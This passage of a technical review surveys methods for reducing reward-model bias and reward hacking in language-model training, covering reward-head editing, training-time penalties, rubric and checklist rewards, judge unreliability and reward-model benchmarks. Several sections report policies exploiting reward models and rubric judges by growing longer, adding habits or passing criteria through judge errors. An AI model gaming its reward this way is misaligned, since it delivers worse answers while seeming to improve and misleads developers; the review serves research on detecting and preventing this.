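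Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining by editing only the scalar head, the list of weights w that turns the hidden state into a score. For each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, they estimate a direction C in which the hidden state tends to move when the attribute changes. They then remove some of the head's dependence on that direction:

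new w = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

If the hidden state had only two numbers, w were (2, 1) and length affected only the first number, then λ = 1 would change w to (0, 1). The score would no longer depend on length, or on anything else the first number represented. Liu and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much the edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, the method uses the responses and their scores, without human labels, to select which edits to apply.

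Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which style conflicted with people's choices, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The models had usually followed style on these pairs, and after the edits they did about as well as guessing. On a third test, which covered several biases, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.9%.

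Liu and colleagues also trained policies on one of the edited reward models, which comes closer to the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. An AI judge rated the quality of responses from 1 to 10. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the original reward model, its average response grew from 274 words to 331, but quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29. Training with the edited one produced an average of 285 words and a quality score of 4.53. For a small Llama model, quality was about the same with either reward model. Both policies were less sycophantic when trained with the edited one. These results are encouraging, but the main comparison did not include factual accuracy or confidence, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

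### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining a reward model on its own failures would stop policies from exploiting it. They collected about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, one response scored high and had none of the known bad habits, while the other had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy with the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy picked up were new.

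Dynalize is a method for detecting and penalizing bad habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then write a new penalty, such as one for asking several questions in a single reply. A smaller language model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. Penalties that no longer apply to any response are removed from the list.

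| | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak score on both benchmarks and greatly reduced the decline that followed. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the method also led when another company's model was the judge. Without penalties, more than 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and the average was over four per reply, compared with under two with penalties.

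The method cannot prevent a habit from appearing, and it misses any habit the language model does not flag as bad. For example, replies that began with "Okay" kept becoming more common until a penalty explicitly covered them.

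## Rewards from written criteria

The penalties Baldo and colleagues added during training were short written rules, and a language model checked each response against them. Developers can build the whole reward this way by writing down the qualities they want and having a language model judge responses by them. They then don't have to rely on a network to infer the right qualities from preference pairs.

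### From principles to rubrics

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with written principles. A language model chose which of two responses better followed a principle, and Anthropic trained an ordinary reward model partly on those choices, so the principles affected the score only indirectly. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024), a language model graded each response against written safety rules during reinforcement learning itself.

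A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It can check a claim or a calculation as it writes, whereas a conventional reward model's scalar head outputs a score directly. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for both kinds. The conventional model with the highest RewardBench score, 95.1, picked the correct answer in only 44.8% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. The best generative model on those pairs got 76.1% right, though its RewardBench score was lower, at 91.0. Two other generative models got only about 57% of the hard pairs right, and all these models had different training data, so the written assessment probably explains only part of the difference.

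A written assessment can still depend on unstated standards. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to judges trained on preference data. A rubric makes the standards explicit. In 2025, several groups began training policies on rubrics written separately for each prompt, since medical advice and a cover letter need different criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that rubrics can also help on problems with checkable answers, because checking the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning.

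### Scoring a medical answer

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, use a simple form of rubric reward. Each criterion for a prompt carries a number of points pᵢ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A language model, called the judge, decides whether each criterion is true of the response, and bᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The reward is:

reward = Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive points)

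Take the earlier question about whether someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen. Response A is again the dangerous advice to take the two together without asking a doctor, and B is the good advice to avoid the combination and call a pharmacist. Response C is a longer answer that gives good advice but ends by saying that a few tablets will do no harm. A rubric with four criteria might score them like this:

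| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against the combination without medical approval | +5 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains that it raises the risk of bleeding | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests asking about a different painkiller | +2 | no | no | yes |
| States or implies that the combination is safe | −8 | yes | no | yes |
| Reward | | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

C earns all 10 positive points but loses 8, so it scores 2 out of 10. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, the rubric ranks B above A and needs no reference answer.

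The result depends on the size of the penalty. If the last criterion subtracted only 2 points, C would score 0.8, the same as B. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a language model reset such penalties so that a fault loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the criteria that the penalty guards. If the penalty here guards all three positive criteria, it should be at least 10 points, which would reduce C's score to 0.

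Some developers instead award points for avoiding faults, using criteria such as "avoids unsafe advice". If the weights stay the same, this raises the maximum score from 10 to 18. Responses to the same prompt stay in the same order because each one gains 8 points.

### Gains over ratings and reward models

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts, with reference answers as a guide. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up fixed points for each criterion.

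On HealthBench, which grades responses in 5,000 medical conversations against doctors' criteria, this version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 7% higher. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded HealthBench, so some of the gain there may come from features it overrates. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions have fixed correct answers.

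A further experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
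| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Writing out criteria improved the score by about 8 points even without a reference answer, and basing the criteria on a reference answer added about 4 more. AI-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones only when the model writing them was given a good answer.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared written criteria with reward models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 chatbot requests, using several responses of varying quality so that the lists would cover ways in which responses actually fail. The same model then graded responses on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts, and small programs checked exact requirements such as keywords. The researchers used weighted averages of the scores to create preference pairs, on which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct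 with DPO.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

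Only the checklists improved all five scores, but the paper's title overstates this result, because the Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use general requests. The checklists' advantage was clearest on the other three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions.

The judge did much worse without a checklist, so using a large model as the judge does not fully explain the gains. In one case, the judge alone gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

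The checklist score ranked RewardBench's safety pairs much less accurately than Skywork did (71.4% compared with 93.0%). One likely reason is that a checklist drawn from a harmful request gives points for fulfilling it. Viswanathan and colleagues do not offer their method as a substitute for safety training.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

All these methods score each response separately, which can make good and mediocre responses hard to tell apart. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, ran into this problem when training models to search the web and write research reports. At first, the judge marked each criterion as unmet (0), partly met (0.5) or met (1). In about half of cases, the score was roughly 1, the maximum. If every report on a prompt gets full marks, reinforcement learning cannot favor the better ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that a judge tends to score a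 report too high when it has nothing to compare it with.

They next asked the judge whether each report won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model. Nearly every report lost, so the scores collapsed towards zero. In the final design, the judge reads both reports and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If J is a report's weighted average, rescaled to between 0 and 1, then:

score = J(new report) ÷ (J(new report) + J(reference report))

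A report with a J of 0.72 scores 0.47 against a reference with a J of 0.80, so it gets credit for coming close to the reference. A report with a J far below the reference's scores much lower.

Jia and colleagues go further and write new criteria for each pair. The judge first lists the main differences between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria that bear on those differences, guided by a set of general principles. For each criterion k it gives a verdict vₖ from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average:

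s = Σₖ wₖvₖ ÷ Σₖ wₖ

In the benchmark tests, the judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two verdicts agree. This guards against bias towards whichever response comes first.

With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the system averaged 89.4 on four tests of ranking accuracy (RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the Chinese part of PPE Preference). The strongest conventional reward model averaged 84.3. Scoring responses separately by the same principles gave 86.1, so comparing responses accounted for most of the advantage. The conventional model had only 8 billion parameters, but the system also led by 82.6 to 77.6 when it and a conventional reward model both used the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 network. In that matchup, the system did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but worse on the other two tests.

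Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of reward. The policies averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. Most of the gain from comparisons over the conventional model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without that benchmark, the gain shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0.

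*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair among eight responses on each criterion separately. This gives each response a win rate per criterion, with ties counting as half a win. Criteria get more weight if they separate the responses clearly and don't duplicate other criteria. A program then constructs two hypothetical responses, one with the best result on every criterion and one with the worst. A response's reward is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is its distance from the hypothetical best and D⁻ is its distance from the hypothetical worst.

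Qwen3-8B trained with MatrixReward averaged 63.0 on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench and WritingBench. The best competing method using pairwise comparisons averaged 61.8, the best using separate scores with adjusted weights averaged 57.4, and the best using separate scores alone averaged 56.1. MatrixReward beat the best method using separate scores alone by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8 on Arena-Hard v2, but by only 1 on WildBench and 2 on WritingBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare responses in pairs, as the training did, and the same model judged responses in both training and evaluation. Judging the comparisons took 2 billion tokens, versus 0.07 billion for separate scores. Asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one request cut this to 0.52 billion and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points.

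A comparison alone cannot show that both responses are unacceptable, so Jia and colleagues add fixed checks of individual responses for requirements such as format or a correct final answer.

### What the list leaves out

Suppose a fourth response to the warfarin question meets all three positive criteria and never suggests that ibuprofen is safe, but tells the user to double the next dose of warfarin after missing one. That advice could cause serious bleeding, and the response still scores a perfect 1.0 on the rubric.

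*Eat Your Precision* points out that a rubric can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it can go wrong. An extra sentence may therefore earn points but rarely loses any. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about faults from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are bad at predicting which faults will matter.

Adding criteria does not necessarily help, because the new ones may repeat the others. Liu and colleagues found that most examples in an existing rubric dataset had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random before training a reward model changed its accuracy by less than half a point.

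Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on incomplete rubrics can make responses worse overall. Strong AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while strong judges without it preferred the starting model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this kind in which the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including certain content. AI judges usually favor longer responses, so their preference for the starting model's shorter ones is fairly strong evidence that training made the responses worse,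 even though the judges weren't people.

A criterion can also reward the wrong thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns about rubrics that add requirements that aren't in the prompt or penalize reasonable caveats. Penalizing such caveats would train a policy to sound more certain than it should.

### What the judge gets wrong

Even a complete list of criteria depends on a judge that applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both.

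During training, the policy began to pass criteria that it had failed before. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these new passes that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, credited responses with claims they had not made, or accepted statements that were only on the same topic as the criterion. In the warfarin example, a judge might accept "ibuprofen can have side effects" as an explanation of the bleeding risk.

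Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem from likelihood, without the three stronger models. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four training runs, the gap's correlation with the stronger models' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a fault in the rubric.

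*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a policy cannot rely on exploiting the same judge error every time. Without this change, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on hard HealthBench prompts rose to 72% under the training judge, but under a stronger judge it peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points, and the peak scores barely changed. The method therefore slows the decline, but a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it.

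Some verdicts are simply inconsistent. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, had a judge apply each criterion to each response five times. If one response passes all five times and another never does, the criterion separates them reliably. If one passes three times and the other twice, the difference is probably noise. Yin and colleagues define the reliability of a criterion as the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from lasting differences between responses:

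ρ = Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Here K is the number of repeated verdicts and φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. With K = 5, the reliability ρ exceeds one half when φ is above 1/6. The method drops a criterion from a prompt's reward unless the verdicts make it likely enough that ρ is at least one half. But it keeps a criterion when there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can exempt any criterion they want to keep.

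Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Removing them raised the average score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria and not just from averaging.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most probable token, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%. A judge that consistently mistakes a vague warning for a clear one would still pass the reliability test.

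### How far criteria solve the problem

Written criteria move much of the difficulty of measuring quality into writing the list and judging answers against it. A specific criterion such as "Explains the bleeding risk" is easy to check but covers only a small part of a good answer. A general one such as "Gives safe and useful advice" covers far more, but the judge then needs nearly the same judgement that developers wanted from a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of such general criteria for every prompt, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

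Jia and colleagues improved their general principles by trying many edits and keeping those that agreed best with people's choices on about 2,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 90.7% with the improved principles and 85.4% with the original ones. The system therefore still learns from human preferences, but it stores what it learns as text.

Storing the standards as text lets people read and correct them. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly. Fixing the same fault with a conventional reward model would have meant collecting new pairs and retraining the model, which might still not have learned the intended standard. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates such repairs by revising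 the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. A person or a model must still notice each fault before it can be repaired.

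## How reward models are tested

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how accurately it ranks responses whose order of quality they trust, whether its scores come from a scalar head, a likelihood ratio or a judge with a rubric. This takes far less work than training a policy with every candidate reward model and asking people to judge the results. But the test helps developers choose a reward model only if those that rank more accurately also produce better policies.

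### Three benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual pairs of responses with sets of four, only one of which is good. The reward model has to give that one the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

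The sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the differences among the right ones.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style. In one example, a correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, yet one reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

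RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a good and a bad response written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. In three of the nine, the bad response has the more elaborate style. On these hard pairs, a leading reward model of 2024 scored the good response higher 46.6% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

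*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests how well reward models judge helpfulness in 37 kinds of situation and harmlessness in 12. Fourteen language models responded to real users' prompts, and GPT-4 scored the responses. Some test items are pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Others are lists in which the reward model must score one response above at least two worse ones, so guessing would be right at most a third of the time. People agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, so a very high score on RMB may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4 on pairs where people disagree with it.

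Zhou and colleagues found that among ten leading reward models, those ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness (correlation −0.57). But across all 19 models in their results, the two rankings correlate positively, at about 0.7. Picking models for their high overall scores can create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal has to be strong on the other to be picked.

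### Scores and chance levels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports very high scores on all three benchmarks for a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports results on two of them for a newer judge built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B.

| Benchmark | Chance | Skywork-Reward-V2, July 2025 | Skill-RM, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 86.5 | 85.0 |
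| RM-Bench, all pairs | 50% | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 50% | 93.5 | – |
| RMB, overall | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists | 89.3 | – |

The Skywork model's weakest result on RewardBench 2 was 67.8% on exact instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database entry with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. RM-Bench scores have much less room to improve. Retraining on better data seems to have raised them more than correcting a biased dataset did, since the reweighting by Wang and colleagues left accuracy on hard pairs below 60%. But RM-Bench took many of its prompts from public datasets, and the Skywork model was trained on public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, so prompts it saw in training may explain some of its score.

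Some papers report much higher scores on RewardBench 2 because they split each set of four responses into three pairs and count each pair separately. Random guessing then scores 50%. If a judge ranks 90% of such pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. In October 2026, *RM-OPD* still used all three benchmarks and kept the stricter rule that every comparison in a set must be right.

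### Benchmark responses and the policy's own responses

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their performance in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model selects one of N responses to a prompt. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses, averaged over seven tests, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark helps developers choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

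Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies than that group did. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO.

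The likely reason is that the benchmark's responses come from 20 language models and some human writers, whereas in training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses. These may resemble each other, and they change as the policy learns. Best-of-N uses a fixed policy, which may be why the benchmark predicted its results better. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

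*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues, however, reported that RM-Bench scores correlated strongly with results after PPO training. Zhou and colleagues compared RMB scores only with best-of-N results, because reinforcement learning was too slow and unstable.

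### Errors that harm training and errors that help

Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes matter in reinforcement learning. The policy computes a number for each response y, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. In the simplest case, where learning about one response has no direct effect on the others, the logit changes at the rate:

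π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is the current probability of response y, r(y) is its score, and the average is over the policy's own responses. A response's probability therefore rises only if it scores above average, and it rises faster if the response is already likely.

Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that these deserve rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent response's logit rises at 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the excellent response has little advantage and the policy may take a very long time to learn it.

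If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent response gains. This error is beneficial. Shang and colleagues proved that the time it saves can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. They sort errors into these classes:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy learns to write the bad response |
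| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless: the response becomes less likely anyway |
| A response the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless: it barely affects training |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy moves past it |

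The proofs assume a simplified policy with a single prompt. They also show that a mediocre response similar to the excellent one need not hold the policy back, since learning to write it can help the policy learn to write the better one.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the average that the reward model gives to the starting policy's own responses. Suppose the policy's responses average 1.0, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would usually make the rejected response less likely. The metric can be too lenient, since training would also make the preferred response less likely, and that response might have been excellent.

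The test of the measure used four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with 13 different reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with improvement, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the language model was likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the responses, so it does not depend entirely on ArmoRM.

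### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A reward model can also rank a pair correctly because of a feature unrelated to quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response offers comfort and practical advice in bullet points, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. A judge correctly prefers the first but gives the bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on this judge's verdicts could learn to add bullet points without the comfort.

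Generative reward models explain their verdicts, so Lai and colleagues could check the explanations. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair, based on raters' comments where these existed, and then to check whether the reward model's explanation identified the same deciding factors. The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons were right.

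Two judges with nearly equal accuracy had very different fidelity scores. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. Their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%, respectively. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

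Across the judges tested, plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policies' average benchmark results at 0.366, and the fidelity score correlated at 0.947. The paper does not state how many judges these figures cover, but it describes training results for seven. If the correlations cover those seven, their 95% intervals are about −0.5 to 0.9 for accuracy and about 0.7 to 0.99 for the fidelity score.

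The low figure for plain accuracy also depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, all versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, plain accuracy correlates with the results at about 0.81 and the fidelity score at about 0.90. The fidelity score may therefore be most useful for catching the occasional judge that is accurate but unsafe to train on.

Training the judges provides better evidence. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first judge and 53.9 before training.

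These results do not show that judges reach their verdicts for the reasons they write down. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair may have more than one valid explanation. A judge that reasons like Gemini also has an advantage. The study compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on only 53 examples, where the two mostly agreed. The method cannot test conventional reward models, because they give no reasons.

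### Different users and different wording

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular user wants. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria describing what that user needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, but on the user's own criteria, the responses written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

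Without information about the user, the best model tested reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area, where chance is 50%. It beat chance partly because many people share some of the criteria, such as wanting practical advice. The responses that met the users' criteria were also somewhat more helpful in general, with average helpfulness scores of about 4.9, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. With the user's criteria and history, the same model's accuracy rose to 98–99%.

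Most of the errors therefore came from missing information, as expected from the argument about prompts and readers. Adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into likely criteria. However, the benchmark has only one user per question, so it does not test whether a reward model can change its ranking when two users with different needs ask the same thing. *UXBench Pro* (2026) similarly criticizes RMB and RewardBench 2 for not testing whether a reward model captures different users' preferences.

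A reward model could represent disagreement among human raters by producing many possible scores for a response. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Diffusion Reward Models*, and its scores tended to form separate clusters when raters disagreed more. A single average would hide those clusters, but a developer would still need to know which cluster fits the user.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the rankings depended on wording. They had a language model reword every response while keeping its meaning, and six conventional reward models ranked the pairs again. Their average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models lost more accuracy on paraphrased and translated responses.

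This suggests that the six models were responding mostly to meaning, but the evidence has gaps. One model's accuracy on the original responses is about 6.5 points lower in this test than in the paper's main results, a larger difference than any that paraphrasing caused. Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual rankings change in opposite directions. And a simple program that used only common words such as "the" and "of" could identify which responses met the criteria with 61% to 65% accuracy, so wording did carry some information.

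Scores on this benchmark were only weakly related to training results. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The least accurate reward model, which was close to chance, produced the second-best policy in both tests. Ma and colleagues used a very small policy and no KL penalty, so the results might differ in a more typical setup.

### What a convincing test would need

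A better test of whether a score measures helpfulness would start with responses that people had rated with a particular user in mind. Researchers would extensively reword each response without changing its quality, and separately make small edits that do change its quality, such as removing a warning or correcting a dose. Raters would have to check both kinds of change, because a paraphrase can lose an important caveat and a small edit may not matter.

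The test should compare the size of score changes as well as their direction. Suppose safe advice about warfarin scores 2.0, paraphrases of it score between 1.4 and 2.5, and a dangerous version that leaves out "not" scores 1.9. The reward model ranks the original above the dangerous version, so the comparison counts as correct under ordinary accuracy. But wording affects the score far more than safety does, and some safe paraphrases score below the dangerous advice. RewardBench 2 includes a similar check for short answers, using questions with several right answers.

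Training can lead a policy to produce responses outside any fixed test set. Researchers would therefore also need to train policies on the reward model's score and, at several points in training, have new raters compare their responses with the starting policy's. Comparing these policies with ones trained on simpler scores, such as BLEU with strong references, would show how much the reward model adds.

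AI judges are cheaper than people but may share the reward model's biases. The judge that Ma and colleagues used agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But Gemini had written those pairs to differ sharply on the user's criteria, and the comparison with human raters did not include the trained policies' responses.

Researchers would also need more reward models than most of these studies used, because it takes about 30 of them to distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero. OpenAI's study of summaries included small edits and human ratings of policies trained to different degrees, but it had no paraphrase test and covered only one kind of task.
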